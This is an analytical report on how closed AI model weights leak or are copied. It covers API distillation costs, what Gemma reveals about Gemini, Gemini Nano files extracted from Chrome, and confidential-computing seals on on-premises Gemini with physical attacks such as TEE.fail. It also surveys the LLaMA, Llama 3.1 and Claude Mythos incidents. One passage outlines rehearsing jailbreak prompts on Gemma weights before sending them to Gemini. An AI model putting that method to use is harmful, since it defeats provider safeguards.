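The published Qwen4-35B-A3B would help a thief run the stolen files. Park notes that in November Qwen had not published the detailed formulas for several parts of the new design. The small model uses some of those parts, including the table of word patterns and the new method for handling long texts. Public programs that run the model have to carry out the same calculations, so other developers can now learn much of what the launch post left out by reading the programs' code.

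### Copying a model by training on its answers

A competitor can also copy some of a closed model's ability without obtaining its weights, by sending the model many questions and training its own model to produce similar answers. Researchers call this distillation. Developers often do it with their own models, to make a small one behave more like a large one.

An outsider gets much less information than the owner does. A language model works out a probability for every token it could write next, and Qwen3.8-Max has a vocabulary of about 248,000 tokens. An owner can train the small model to match all of these probabilities. In the usual method, training reduces the quantity

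−Σ p(w) log q(w),

where p(w) is the large model's probability for token w, q(w) is the small model's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Someone who sees only the text knows which token the large model chose but not how likely the others were. The sum then shrinks to a single term, −log q(w), for the chosen token. The outsider can partly make up for this by collecting more answers.

Collecting Qwen4-Max's outputs is cheap. Alibaba charges $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens. If a competitor sends a million questions of 500 tokens each and gets back 4,000 tokens of reasoning and answer for each, the questions cost $750 and the replies $18,000. The competitor still has to pay for training, but it can start from a good open model, and Alibaba now offers one from the same generation.

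A model's answers are more useful for training another model when they include the reasoning, because the new model can learn the steps as well as the result. Alibaba's sample code for Qwen3.8 prints the reasoning before the answer, and Alibaba says the code also works with the QwenCloud API after small changes. A developer worried about copying can hide the reasoning or show only a summary, but this makes it harder for honest customers to check the model's work.

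Qwen3.8-27B, which the DeepLearning.AI article calls a distilled descendant of Qwen3.8-Max, suggests how much ability can pass to a smaller model. In August it scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 58 for Max, with about one ninetieth of the parameters. These scores aren't comparable with the December ones, since the scale has evidently changed. If the article's description is right, this is close to the best case for distillation, because Alibaba had the weights, the full probabilities and its own training data. An outsider's copy would probably be less capable, and weakest on tasks that the outsider's questions to Max didn't cover.

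Alibaba has few ways to stop this. It can limit how much each account may use, look for accounts that send long lists of unrelated questions, and forbid the practice in its terms. But a determined competitor can spread the work over many accounts, and a company with a real product can legitimately send thousands of questions a day. A watermark in the weights wouldn't help either, because the copy has its own weights.

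Distillation is also slower than a leak like Miqu, which gives anyone the whole model at once. It takes a team that knows how to train models weeks of work, and the result is a different and usually weaker model. Alibaba's open models reduce the incentive to distill its closed ones a little further, since a competitor can download Qwen3.8-Max and would need to copy only what Qwen4-Max does better.

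## What Gemma shares with Gemini

Alibaba published one Max model but not the next, whereas Google has kept Gemma open and Gemini closed since it released the first Gemma in early 2024. The two lines share much of their engineering. *Gemma* (Gemma Team, 2024) credits the Gemini programme for code, data, architecture, tuning methods and evaluations.

Gemma 4, released in April 2026, is the current generation. In December, Google released a version of it that predicts how cells respond to drugs (Razzaq, 2026, *Google DeepMind Releases CellGemma, an Open Model for Cell Drug Response*). Gemma downloads had passed one billion by August, according to *Inside the Gemmaverse* (Farabet and Lacombe, 2026), up from the 400 million Google counted when it launched Gemma 4.

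### Shared methods, separate weights

The Gemma team describes training new models. Google could instead have continued training Gemini's weights, much as Mistral apparently made Miqu from Meta's Llama 2 weights. The first two Gemma models had 2 billion and 7 billion parameters and were trained on 3 trillion and 6 trillion tokens of mostly English text, respectively. Unlike Gemini, they couldn't handle images.

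The later reports, *Gemma 2* (2024), *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) and *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), show how Gemma's borrowing from Gemini changed. The tokeniser in the table is the program that splits text into tokens.

| Generation | Parameters | Tokeniser | Help from a larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, early 2024 | 2 and 7 billion | Part of Gemini's | Compared answers to help choose the tuning data |
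| Gemma 2, mid-2024 | 2, 9 and 27 billion | Gemini's | Taught the two smaller sizes and wrote most of the tuning answers |
| Gemma 3, March 2025 | 1 to 27 billion | Gemini 2.0's | Taught every size |
| Gemma 4, April 2026 | 2.3 to 31 billion | Gemini 2.5's | Not specified, but the training was "similar" to Gemma 3's |

Google used distillation to train Gemma 3, so the small model learned from a large model's probabilities as well as its text. At each position in the training text, Google sampled 256 of the large model's roughly 262,000 next-token probabilities, favouring the higher ones, set the rest to zero and rescaled the sample to add up to 1. The small model then learned to match those 256 numbers.

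To measure how much a small model gains by learning from a larger one, the Gemma 2 team trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens in two ways. The model averaged 60.3 on three tests when it learned from the text alone and 67.7 when it learned from a 7-billion-parameter teacher model.

Google doesn't name the teacher models for Gemma 2 or Gemma 3. The teacher for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 was probably the 27-billion-parameter version, because the team refers to its "target distillation from 27B to 9B". For Gemma 3, Google distilled even the 27-billion-parameter version and tuned it on the outputs of a "large" teacher. It had published no larger Gemma, so Gemini is the obvious candidate. Gemini and Gemma also share a tokeniser, which makes it simpler to pass probabilities from one model to the other. The team also removed examples of "mistaken self-identification" from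 the tuning data, which could include answers in which another model gave its own name. Google may instead have trained a separate large model just for teaching.

### What an outsider can learn about Gemini

The tokeniser is the only component that outsiders can be sure Gemma and Gemini share. It shows exactly how the corresponding Gemini version splits text, which helps estimate costs but reveals little about how the model works.

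Gemma's design gives hints about Gemini's. In Gemma 3, five of every six layers attend to only the last 1,024 tokens, and the sixth attends to the whole text. This saves a lot of memory on long documents, with little loss of quality in the team's tests. Google describes Gemma 3 as "codesigned" with Gemini, so a competitor might guess that Gemini does something similar. But Google designed Gemma for phones, laptops and single graphics cards, and may have made different choices for models that run in its data centres.

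Anyone with Gemma's weights can also test whether a particular document was in its training data. The first Gemma team did this with 10,000 documents from each of its data collections, giving the model the first 50 tokens of a document and checking whether it continued with the next 50 word for word. A match would be weaker evidence that Gemini was trained on the document, since the team says only that Gemini's data "inspired" Gemma's.

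An attacker can also use Gemma's weights to practise without Google noticing. They can try millions of prompts on a private copy, then send Gemini the ones that best get past Gemma's refusals. Some may work, because Google tunes the two lines under similar safety policies. But Google can also put filters around a hosted model, and an attacker can't study those on a copy of Gemma.

Google's own comparison of Gemma 3 with Gemini suggests which abilities a small model can absorb.

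| Test | Gemma 3 27B | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 2.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 89.0 | 86.5 | 91.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 34.2 | 36.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (a broad, difficult exam) | 67.5 | 75.8 | 79.1 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10.0 | 24.9 | 44.3 |

Gemma nearly matched Gemini 2.0 Pro in mathematics but answered less than a quarter as many factual questions correctly. Twenty-seven billion parameters seem to be enough to learn how to solve equations but not to store a large number of facts. The difference was modest on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people comparing answers without knowing which model wrote them. The two models' scores imply that raters preferred Gemini 2.0 Pro about 56% of the time.

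None of this gives anyone Gemini's weights, which are a different and probably much longer list of numbers that can't be calculated from Gemma's. Google doesn't disclose how many there are. Its table of Arena scores lists the size of each open model but leaves Gemini's blank.

Google's open models do catch up with its older closed ones, however. The 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 scored 85.2 on MMLU-Pro and 84.3 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Gemini 2.0 Pro, one of Google's strongest models in early 2025, had scored 79.1 and 64.7. The comparison seems fair because Gemma 3 has almost identical scores in both reports, although Gemma 4 reasoned before answering. The Gemma 4 team doesn't report a SimpleQA score, so the gap in factual knowledge may remain. If the weights of Gemini 2.0 Pro leaked today, many users would have little reason to prefer them to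 a free model that runs on one gaming graphics card.

### Gemini Nano, a closed model with an open base

In April 2026, Google said its small closed model, Gemini Nano, was available on more than 140 million devices. The newest version, Nano 4, comes in two sizes. According to 9to5Google's *Google previews Gemini Nano 4 for Android AICore, coming this year* (2026), Google based the faster one on the smallest Gemma 4 model and the more capable one on the next size up.

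The base models are therefore public. Google also tells app developers, in *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview* (Chou and Chang, 2026), that code they write for Gemma 4 will work on phones with Nano 4. Someone who extracted Nano 4 from a phone would gain whatever Google had added, such as further tuning and adjustments for particular chips, which could help a rival phone maker a little.

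Only Nano 4 has this link to Gemma 4, according to AI Engineer's (2026) summary of a talk by Google staff. Most devices still run earlier versions. *Want Google's smartest Gemini features?* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that in August Google listed seven phones with Nano 4, four of its own and three Samsung foldables.

Android keeps Nano in a system service called AICore. Apps send AICore requests and get answers back, so one copy serves the whole phone and app developers never receive the weights. A Google speaker at the same event compared AICore to a managed cloud service. Google isolates AICore from most other software on the phone and gives it no direct internet access. Google presents these measures as protection for users' data, but they also make the model file harder to reach.

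### Copies taken from Chrome

A desktop computer offers less protection, because its owner can normally open any file on it. Chrome downloads Gemini Nano to desktop computers by default as a file called weights.bin. In May 2026 many users discovered the file and complained, mostly because it took up about 4 GB and they hadn't asked for it. Google said it was adding an option in Chrome's settings to delete the file, according to Android Authority's *Google weighs in on Chrome's weights.bin controversy* (2026).

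People had been copying such files for much longer. Since about 2024, several users have posted files on Hugging Face that they describe as Gemini Nano. One page, *Gemini Nano Extracted from Chrome Canary Version 128.0.6557.0*, names the test version of the browser that the file came from. Google doesn't appear to have confirmed that any are genuine, but at least some probably are, since copying a real one takes little more than finding the right folder.

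If the files are genuine, the weights of Gemini Nano, a closed Google model, have been circulating on the same site as Miqu but have drawn far less attention. Nano is smaller than several Gemma models that anyone can legally download, so people would copy it mainly out of curiosity about how Google's product works.

Chrome checks for a new version of Nano when it starts, according to Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome*, so Google can replace the model on its users' machines. The reposted files would still have any flaw that such an update fixed.

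### Gemini Robotics On-Device

Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics On-Device in June 2025. The model turns camera images and instructions into movements. It runs on the robot's own computer, so the robot can keep working without a network connection. Google offered the model to developers through a trusted-tester programme and said they could adapt it to a new task with 50 to 100 demonstrations.

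Google lets selected outside testers use a closed model on machines in their own buildings, which probably makes this the closest of its arrangements to the one behind Miqu. A tester's employee could at least try to copy the files. Google doesn't appear to have said publicly how it protects them or whether it marks each tester's copy.

A leak would interest fewer people than Miqu did, since the model is of little use without a suitable robot. Competing robotics companies would benefit most, because recordings of robots performing tasks are much scarcer than text, and what the model learned from them would be hard to reproduce. Google also has fewer testers to question than Mistral would have if it sold a general model to many businesses, so a leak would be easier to trace even without a watermark.

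### What Google lets out of its data centres

Google puts small models on ordinary devices, but large Gemini models leave its data centres only on sealed servers. Size alone doesn't explain which models are closed. The largest Gemma 4 is 64 GB at 16 bits per weight, many times the size of the Gemini Nano file that Chrome downloads, and Google gives it away. Nano is weaker but closed, probably because Google sells it as part of a product and wants to control how it behaves and when it changes. Nano's modest protection would be inadequate for a large Gemini model.

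Letting small models leave Google's servers also becomes riskier as those models improve. The smallest Gemma 4, with 2.3 billion parameters, scores 43.4 on GPQA Diamond, while the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 42.4 a year earlier. Abilities that recently required a powerful graphics card are now available in models that run on phones, where Google has the least control over who copies them.

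The first Gemma team called the release of weights irreversible and admitted that Google couldn't stop people from retraining Gemma for malicious purposes, though its terms of use forbade this. The team judged the added risk negligible because more capable models were already available, but wrote that Google might consider "staggered releases or alternative access mechanisms" as capabilities advanced. The Gemma 4 team says it still tests its models in line with Google's Frontier Safety Framework. If a phone-sized model proved too dangerous to publish, Google would probably have to keep it off phones too, since phone owners could copy the weights even if Google didn't publish them.

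## Gemini on customers' own premises

Since 2025 Google has installed Gemini models on servers in customers' buildings, mostly for governments, banks and manufacturers. Google uses hardware that is supposed to run the model without letting anyone on site read the weights, whereas Mistral relies on a contract to protect its weights.

### From announcement to a single server

Google announced in April 2025 that it would offer Gemini on customers' own premises. In *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises*, Shirodkar (2025) wrote that Gemini would run on Nvidia's Blackwell processors as part of Google Distributed Cloud, and that customers could buy the machines through Google or their usual suppliers, including Dell. The US government had already authorised the air-gapped version of Google Distributed Cloud, which has no outside connection, for Secret and Top Secret work.

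Google made Gemini generally available on the air-gapped version in August 2025 and offered a preview on the connected version, according to SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers*. Early customers included three Singaporean government agencies and KDDI, a Japanese telecoms company.

In April 2026 Cirrascale, a San Diego company that runs AI servers for other businesses, began previewing a smaller installation, with general availability planned for June or July. Dave Driggers, its chief executive, told VentureBeat that a private installation on Google's own chips required "a gigantic footprint". VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) describes the smaller version as a Dell machine with eight Nvidia GPUs that works without a network connection. Customers can order as few as one machine and keep it in Cirrascale's data centre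 or their own.

VentureBeat contrasts this product with Google Distributed Cloud, saying that the weights leave Google's infrastructure entirely. But Cirrascale (2026) says in its press release that it delivers Gemini through Google Distributed Cloud, whose connected version already ran on customer-owned hardware. The main novelty seems to be that another company sells and looks after the machine.

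Driggers also said that customers get "full blown Gemini", but Google Cloud's technical documentation for the connected version lists only one supported model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from the faster and cheaper of Google's main model lines. In April 2026, Sambi announced a preview of newer Flash models. NVIDIA wrote in May that Gemini 3.0 was in preview on a newer Dell server, but did not specify Flash or Pro. If Google mostly installs Flash models, a broken seal would harm the company less than the press coverage of its "crown jewel" suggests.

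### How the seal works

On an ordinary server, administrators can read a model's weights from memory while the model runs. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. Google Cloud runs Gemini in confidential virtual machines, which are simulated computers whose memory is hidden even from the administrators of the physical computers they run on.

Google hasn't published the whole procedure for Gemini, but the standard one goes as follows.

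1. The developer encrypts the weights and keeps the key. The encrypted file can then sit on any disk.
2. The customer's server starts a confidential virtual machine, and the processor encrypts the memory that this machine uses.
3. The processor calculates a hash of the software inside, a number that changes if anyone alters the software, and signs a report containing it. The GPUs sign reports of their own. This is attestation.
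4. A checking service compares the report with a list of approved software. If it matches, the service releases the key to the virtual machine.
5. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and sends them over an encrypted link to the GPUs, which run the model.
6. When the power goes off, the memory loses its contents, including the readable weights and the key.

The signature makes step 4 possible. Write *m* for the hash of the software, *n* for a random number that the checking service has just sent, and *k* for a public key that the virtual machine has just created. The processor returns roughly

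Sign(*s*, *m*, *n*, *k*),

where *s* is a secret signing key that only a protected part of the processor can use. The service checks the signature against the chipmaker's certificates, looks up *m* in its list, and makes sure that *n* is the number it sent, so that nobody can reuse an old report. It then encrypts the weights' key with *k*, and only that virtual machine can open the result.

If an administrator edits the software to save the weights to a portable drive, *m* changes and the service does not release the key. But anyone who obtains *s* can sign a report containing the approved *m* on a machine running different software.

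According to Nvidia's documentation, a protected system can run at up to 98% of an unprotected one's speed, so the protection needn't slow it much. Dell claims that models and data stay encrypted from system memory to GPU memory. The sellers don't always advertise that the protection also keeps the customer out. Kumar, in *NVIDIA and Google Partnership Gains Momentum*, presented it as a way to protect users' prompts and fine-tuning data. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* is more direct, giving the purpose as protecting "model weights and prompt data in use".

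### Who holds the keys

Intel's white paper *Confidential Computing* describes a system in which the owner of the workload, rather than the machine's administrators, holds the decryption key. Google owns the Gemini weights on a customer's premises, so it presumably holds the key to them. The setup process for the connected version is consistent with this. Customers must buy a specific hardware configuration and give Google the machine's identification numbers and access codes for an Intel service used in attestation. A Google technician then visits to install the software.

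The machine must also stay in contact with Google. If the connection fails for more than 30 minutes, the confidential virtual machines shut down until it returns. Google could presumably use the same mechanism to stop a customer's model within about half an hour, which gives it much more control than Mistral has over a copy on a customer's server. The drawback for customers is that a long internet failure stops Gemini even though the model is in the same building.

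An air-gapped machine can't contact Google for attestation, the check that it is running approved software. Neither Google nor Cirrascale has explained publicly how attestation works without a connection. Google could put a checking service inside the air-gapped installation, or have a technician load the key once, in a form that only that machine, running the approved software, can recover. Either way, everything needed to decrypt the weights would be in the customer's building, and Google couldn't refuse a suspicious request for the key.

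Driggers told VentureBeat that the model exists only in volatile memory, which loses its contents without power, so "as soon as the power is off, the model is gone". This is probably true of the readable weights but harder to believe of the encrypted ones, because a bank with no outside connection would then lose Gemini at every power cut and have to wait for someone to reload it. Google's certified connected machine has six drives, totaling about 92 terabytes, to store data for the virtual machines that run Gemini, and they have ample room for an encrypted copy.

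To install a new version of Gemini, the customer can briefly connect the machine to Google over a private link. Driggers said that for customers who never allow a connection, Cirrascale would wipe the server and bring another one with the new version.

### Physical attacks on the hardware

VentureBeat reported that even someone who physically had the machine couldn't extract the weights. Research on the underlying processors gives reason to doubt that.

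In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published *TEE.fail*, an attack on the protected environments in Intel, AMD and Nvidia server hardware. A device placed between the server's memory modules and their slots records encrypted data as it passes. The equipment cost under $1,000. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces this attack, and a similar one called Battering RAM, to a shortcut in how server processors encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value, so an attacker who sees enough traffic can work out some of the data without breaking the encryption.

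The most valuable thing an attacker can recover this way is the signing key, *s* in the formula above. SecurityWeek reported that the researchers could extract attestation keys and use them to undermine Nvidia's GPU protection too, so that AI software would appear protected when it wasn't. According to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, Nvidia's attestation reports also weren't tied to a particular virtual machine, so an attacker could present a genuine report from a different GPU.

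This matters for Gemini because Google's certified connected machine contains the affected parts. It has eight Nvidia H200 GPUs, which are on the list of affected GPUs, and two Intel Xeon Platinum 8592+ processors, from Intel's fifth generation of Xeon Scalable chips. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a security announcement, lists that generation as affected, along with the fourth generation and the newer Xeon 6. Google bases its attestation for this machine on Intel's SGX, one of the technologies the researchers broke.

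The chipmakers don't intend to fix the problem on current products. Intel repeated that its technology isn't designed to stop such physical attacks. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD said the same and added that it planned no mitigations. According to *TEE Anchor*, a real fix would require changing the processor's encryption circuits. An older version of SGX for consumer computers resisted such attacks because its encryption varied with every write.

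Excluding physical attacks is reasonable for a cloud. *TEE Anchor* notes that machines in tightly guarded data centres are harder to attack, since someone has to install the device by hand. On a customer's premises, though, the people guarding the room are the ones the seal is supposed to keep out. A bank's vault protects the server from burglars, but it doesn't protect Google's weights from the bank's own engineers. A government could also order a machine in order to study it. Driggers presented smaller countries where Google has no data centres as a market, and a state could put considerable resources into attacking a machine on its own territory.

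Some attacks don't require opening the machine. In May 2026, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* described a software-only method for extracting the secret from which an older AMD server processor, code-named Milan, derives its signing key. The attack doesn't apply to Google's certified machine, which uses Intel processors, but it shows that chips of this kind can have flaws that a customer's administrator could exploit with software alone.

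Nobody has publicly extracted Gemini's weights in any of these ways. TEE.fail took keys from machines in a laboratory, and a thief with a key would still have to get a complete, working copy of the model without Google noticing. Driggers also described a tamper response: "You do anything that is against confidential compute, and it's gone." He said the machine then marks itself as violated and has to go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google, but he didn't explain what triggers this. Intel describes the TEE.fail device as passive, meaning it only reads traffic, which is probably harder for a machine to detect than an attempt to change something.

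Google hasn't said whether it watermarks the weights differently on each machine, which would let it trace a leaked copy to the customer whose machine it came from.

### What an employee could take

The employee who leaked Miqu only had to copy files and upload them. An employee at a bank with a Gemini machine might copy the encrypted weights, but they would be useless without the key. Stealing the whole server would take several people and a van, and a connected machine would stop working within half an hour. To get usable weights, the employee would have to open the server and carry out a laboratory attack, which takes far more skill and intent than posting a file on a message board. The seal therefore stops the kind of leak that Mistral suffered, but it can't be relied on to stop a well-equipped thief.

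As with hosted access, the employee could leak answers or a password, and also colleagues' prompts if the employer's systems record them. But on an isolated network, the password would work only for people who can already reach the machine.

The seal doesn't prevent distillation either, and on customers' premises Google may be unable to limit accounts or look for suspicious patterns. Dell's *A Partnership Made for Data Control* (2025) advertises a flat licence per server with no limits or tracking, so questions cost the customer nothing extra. A customer's staff could run the server overnight to generate training data, and on an air-gapped site Google wouldn't find out. The main limit would be how many questions one server can answer in a day.

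Google's customers also have less freedom to change the model than Mistral's, who can retrain readable weights however they like. Shirodkar recommends giving Gemini a company's documents to consult when it answers, which makes retraining unnecessary in many cases. Kumar's reference to fine-tuning data suggests Google may allow some tuning inside the sealed environment. A customer that wanted to rebuild the model for an unusual task, or keep running it after its contract ended, would be better off with readable weights or an open model.

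### Apple's Gemini-based Siri

Apple and Google announced a different arrangement in a joint statement on 12 January 2026 (Google, 2026). They said that the next generation of Apple's own AI models would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology" and would power a more personal version of Siri, Apple's voice assistant. The models would run on Apple's devices and on Private Cloud Compute, the company's system for answering requests on servers without storing them.

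Apple introduced five models in June and has published where each one runs. The sizes and locations in this table come from Apple, except for the size of the largest model, which comes from a press report.

| Model | Parameters | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | 3 billion | Apple devices |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | 20 billion, with 1 to 4 billion active at a time | Apple's more powerful devices |
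| AFM 3 Cloud | Not disclosed | Servers with Apple's chips |
| ADM 3 Cloud, for images | Not disclosed | Servers with Apple's chips |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Reportedly 1.2 trillion | Nvidia GPUs in Google Cloud |

The Next Web's *Apple rebuilt Siri on Google’s AI and Nvidia’s chips* (2026) gives the 1.2 trillion figure. It also says that all five models are built for Apple's chips, which is wrong for Cloud Pro.

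Accounts conflict on whether Apple ever had Gemini's weights. In March 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that Apple had "complete access to the Gemini model in its own data center facilities", as quoted by Gruber (2026). Gruber, who writes about Apple, took this to mean that Apple could run Gemini-based models in Apple's buildings. MacRumors' *Apple Can Create Smaller On-Device AI Models From Google's Gemini* (2026) paraphrased the same report as Google giving Apple access "in its own data centers", which could equally mean Google's.

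Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president for AI, said publicly in June that Apple had trained the four models for its own chips on proprietary data and "refined" them "using outputs from Gemini frontier models", according to MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026). So Apple did use Gemini to train smaller models, which requires only Gemini's answers, not its weights. The paraphrase of The Information's report describes the same process, with Apple collecting Gemini's answers and reasoning and feeding them to a smaller model.

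Neither company has confirmed that Apple received a copy of Gemini itself. The claim rests on one anonymous source, and nothing Apple has announced would have required a copy. According to *Apple's Foundation Models Will Be Gemini*, the Financial Times reported that the deal was a cloud-computing contract rather than a licence, which would also be consistent with Google keeping the weights. The Information's source may have been describing the smaller models, which Apple does run on its own servers. But Apple hasn't denied holding Gemini's weights. Its software chief, Craig Federighi, said only that Apple used "none of the models that Google deploys to its customers" (*Apple Downplays Concerns Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy*, Bloomberg Government, 2026), and a custom version of Gemini would fit that description.

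Apple's technical post says that all the models "shared a common initial foundation before specializing", and that Apple trained them on cloud TPUs, which Google designs. The foundation was probably shared data and early training, since a 3-billion-parameter model can't simply inherit the weights of one several hundred times its size, but the post doesn't rule out a set of Gemini weights.

Whatever Apple received, it now holds the weights of several models that learned from Gemini, and it has put two of them on its customers' devices. Customers could try to extract those two, as people did with Gemini Nano. Google must have accepted that risk when it agreed to the training. Neither company has said whether Apple may keep using the models if the collaboration ends.

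### Shielding users from Google

For Cloud Pro, Apple uses the same kind of hardware as the on-premises Gemini machines, but to protect people's Siri requests on a server that belongs to Google. The iPhone checks Google's machine before sending a request, whereas in the on-premises product Google checks the customer's machine before releasing a key. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple controls all the software, and its devices will trust only software that Apple has approved. If this works, Google's staff can't read the requests even though they run the data center.

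Apple says it doesn't rely solely on confidential computing. In case one chipmaker's protection fails, it bases attestation for the components that could leak user data on hardware from at least two independent manufacturers, so an attacker who stole Intel's signing key would still have to forge a second report. Apple also keeps a permanent record of every Google Cloud machine in the system, to make it harder to slip in a tampered one. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, say that Google contributes its own security chip, Titan, and that the two companies wrote open-source software for the underlying servers so that outsiders can inspect it.

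These descriptions come from the companies themselves. Apple said in June that it would phase in the full set of protections over the summer, and The Next Web noted at the time that nobody had published an independent audit of the Google Cloud part. Apple promised to publish the software and give security researchers access to working machines, which is more than Google offers for its on-premises version of Gemini.

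Google could use some of this design on customers' premises. Its documentation for the connected machine describes attestation through Intel alone, so adding a check by a second manufacturer would make a stolen Intel key less useful. A record of approved machines would help less, because the most likely attacker on a customer's premises already has an approved machine.

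## Leaks from other restricted releases

Miqu is the only publicly known leak of a partner's copy of a Mistral, Alibaba or Google model, which is little to generalise from. Other developers have had comparable incidents. The weights of Meta's first LLaMA models leaked in 2023, and those of Llama 3.1 405B apparently leaked in 2024. In April 2026, outsiders reportedly used Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected organisations, but there is no sign that they obtained its weights.

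### LLaMA, 2023

Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 as a family of language models for research. Researchers had to apply for the weights, and Meta decided case by case, according to CyberScoop. On 3 March someone posted a link to the files on 4chan, where a link to Miqu would appear the following January. This was only a week after Meta began taking requests, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*, which described the leak as the first time a major technology company's confidential AI model had reached the general public.

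The link was to a torrent, which has no central copy for the owner to take down because people who download it also pass pieces of it to each other. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the torrent contained the full set of models, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. At two bytes per weight, that is about 236 GB. Someone also asked Meta on its GitHub page to add the torrent link.

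4chan may not have been the only source of the files. On 6 March, The Verge asked a developer called shawwn about downloading the models from 4chan, and shawwn replied, "I downloaded it from Facebook, actually." If shawwn didn't have Meta's approval, the company's own download system was also giving the files to unapproved users.

The number of researchers Meta approved doesn't appear to be public. In June 2023 Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the senior members of a US Senate subcommittee on technology, asked Meta's chief executive for it in a letter (Hawley, 2023). They also asked how Meta had vetted the applicants, what it had done to stop them from passing the files on, and whether it had sent any takedown notices. They called the leak regrettable "but predictable" and argued that Meta should have known the model would spread.

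They were probably right. Meta was giving the complete files to people at many outside institutions, and the model was among the most capable that anyone could run independently.

The senators also asked whether Meta had considered offering the model through an API or in a restricted environment on its own servers. Either would have suited some of the research Meta wanted, such as checking the model's answers for bias. Research that requires changing or inspecting the weights is much harder to do that way, and the senators acknowledged that access to the full model allows kinds of testing that closed systems don't.

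Three months after the leak, the senators had only weak evidence of harm. They cited people using LLaMA to write Tinder profiles and conversations, and Alpaca, a Stanford chatbot built on LLaMA that its makers withdrew because it gave incorrect and troubling answers. Stanford researchers could presumably have obtained LLaMA legitimately, without the leak. The senators' more serious examples, including sexual deepfakes and malware, came from Stable Diffusion, which was already open, and ChatGPT, which was closed.

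A Meta spokesperson told CyberScoop that the company shared such models so researchers could help evaluate them. Later that year Meta made its next model, Llama 2, open-weight, which removed the need to vet anyone. The leak may have made that decision easier, but Meta also had commercial reasons. The senators noted that Meta's chief AI scientist had described open models as key to the company's success.

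### Llama 3.1 405B, 2024

Meta intended to publish its 405-billion-parameter model, and the model's Hugging Face page gives the release date as 23 July 2024. GenAI360's newsletter from that day, *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked*, reported that the model had "allegedly" leaked on Hugging Face and 4chan the day before. NewBeeNLP's *What the Leaked Llama 3.1 405B Reveals About Meta's Newest LLM* dates a user's report of the leak to the early morning of 23 July, which could be the same night in another time zone.

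The evidence is weaker than for LLaMA because both accounts are second-hand, but the size of the files supports them. NewBeeNLP gives it as roughly 763.84 GB, based on archived download links. If that figure is in binary gigabytes, which download tools often use, the files took up about 820 GB, close to the 810 GB that 405 billion weights need at 16 bits each. The leak was therefore probably real and, unlike Miqu, at full precision.

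It is unclear who was responsible. NewBeeNLP writes that a Hugging Face page with the model disappeared, apparently because its owner had failed to make it private in time. If so, the leak was an accident. The owner could have been someone at Meta or at one of the companies that needed the files early to offer the model on release day. There is also an unconfirmed story that somebody named a copy after Miqu, but the page needed to check it is gone.

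Hardly anyone would have gained much from the early copy. A home connection of 100 megabits per second needs about 18 hours to download 820 GB, so many people would have finished around when Meta published the official version. They would then have needed several data-centre GPUs to run it. But Meta lost a day's control over who had the files, and people could get them without accepting its licence or sharing their contact details, both of which its Hugging Face page requires. Early test results also leaked, showing the model ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o on some tasks and behind it on others.

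### Claude Mythos Preview, 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave "some 40-plus" technology firms and other institutions access to Mythos Preview for defensive work, according to Tech Brew (2026). Anthropic said the model could enable dangerous cyberattacks and that it wouldn't make this version generally available. The members used it to find flaws in their own software before attackers did. Mozilla, for instance, said it had found and patched 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox with a preview of the model, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

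Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement. Its source was one unnamed person, backed by documents, who also provided screenshots and a live demonstration, according to the longer extract in Daring Fireball's *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access to Anthropic's Supposedly-Super-Dangerous Claude* (2026). The demonstration is strong evidence that the access was real, and it suggests that the source belonged to the group.

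The group seems to have needed a way into a system that already had access to Anthropic's models, and the location of Mythos. It reportedly used the credentials of a forum member who worked for an outside contractor that evaluates those models (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Hackers had earlier stolen data from Mercor, a company that makes AI training data, and the data revealed details of Anthropic's other models. The group used these details to make "an educated guess" about where Mythos was, according to Robert Hart's article for The Verge, reposted in TechYes' *Anthropic claude mythos breach humiliation* (2026).

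People can guess an address, so keeping it secret is weak protection. Before answering a request, a server should check that the login is valid and that its owner may use that particular model. If the reports are right, the contractor's login passed the first check, and the second was either missing or too permissive. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model on launch* likewise blamed relying on vendors' environments instead of technical controls. Anthropic hasn't confirmed any of these details, so the fault may have been different.

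Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had found no indication that the activity went beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. According to VKTR, the company hadn't confirmed how the group got in, whether it had cut off the access, or whether anyone had used the model's attack capabilities.

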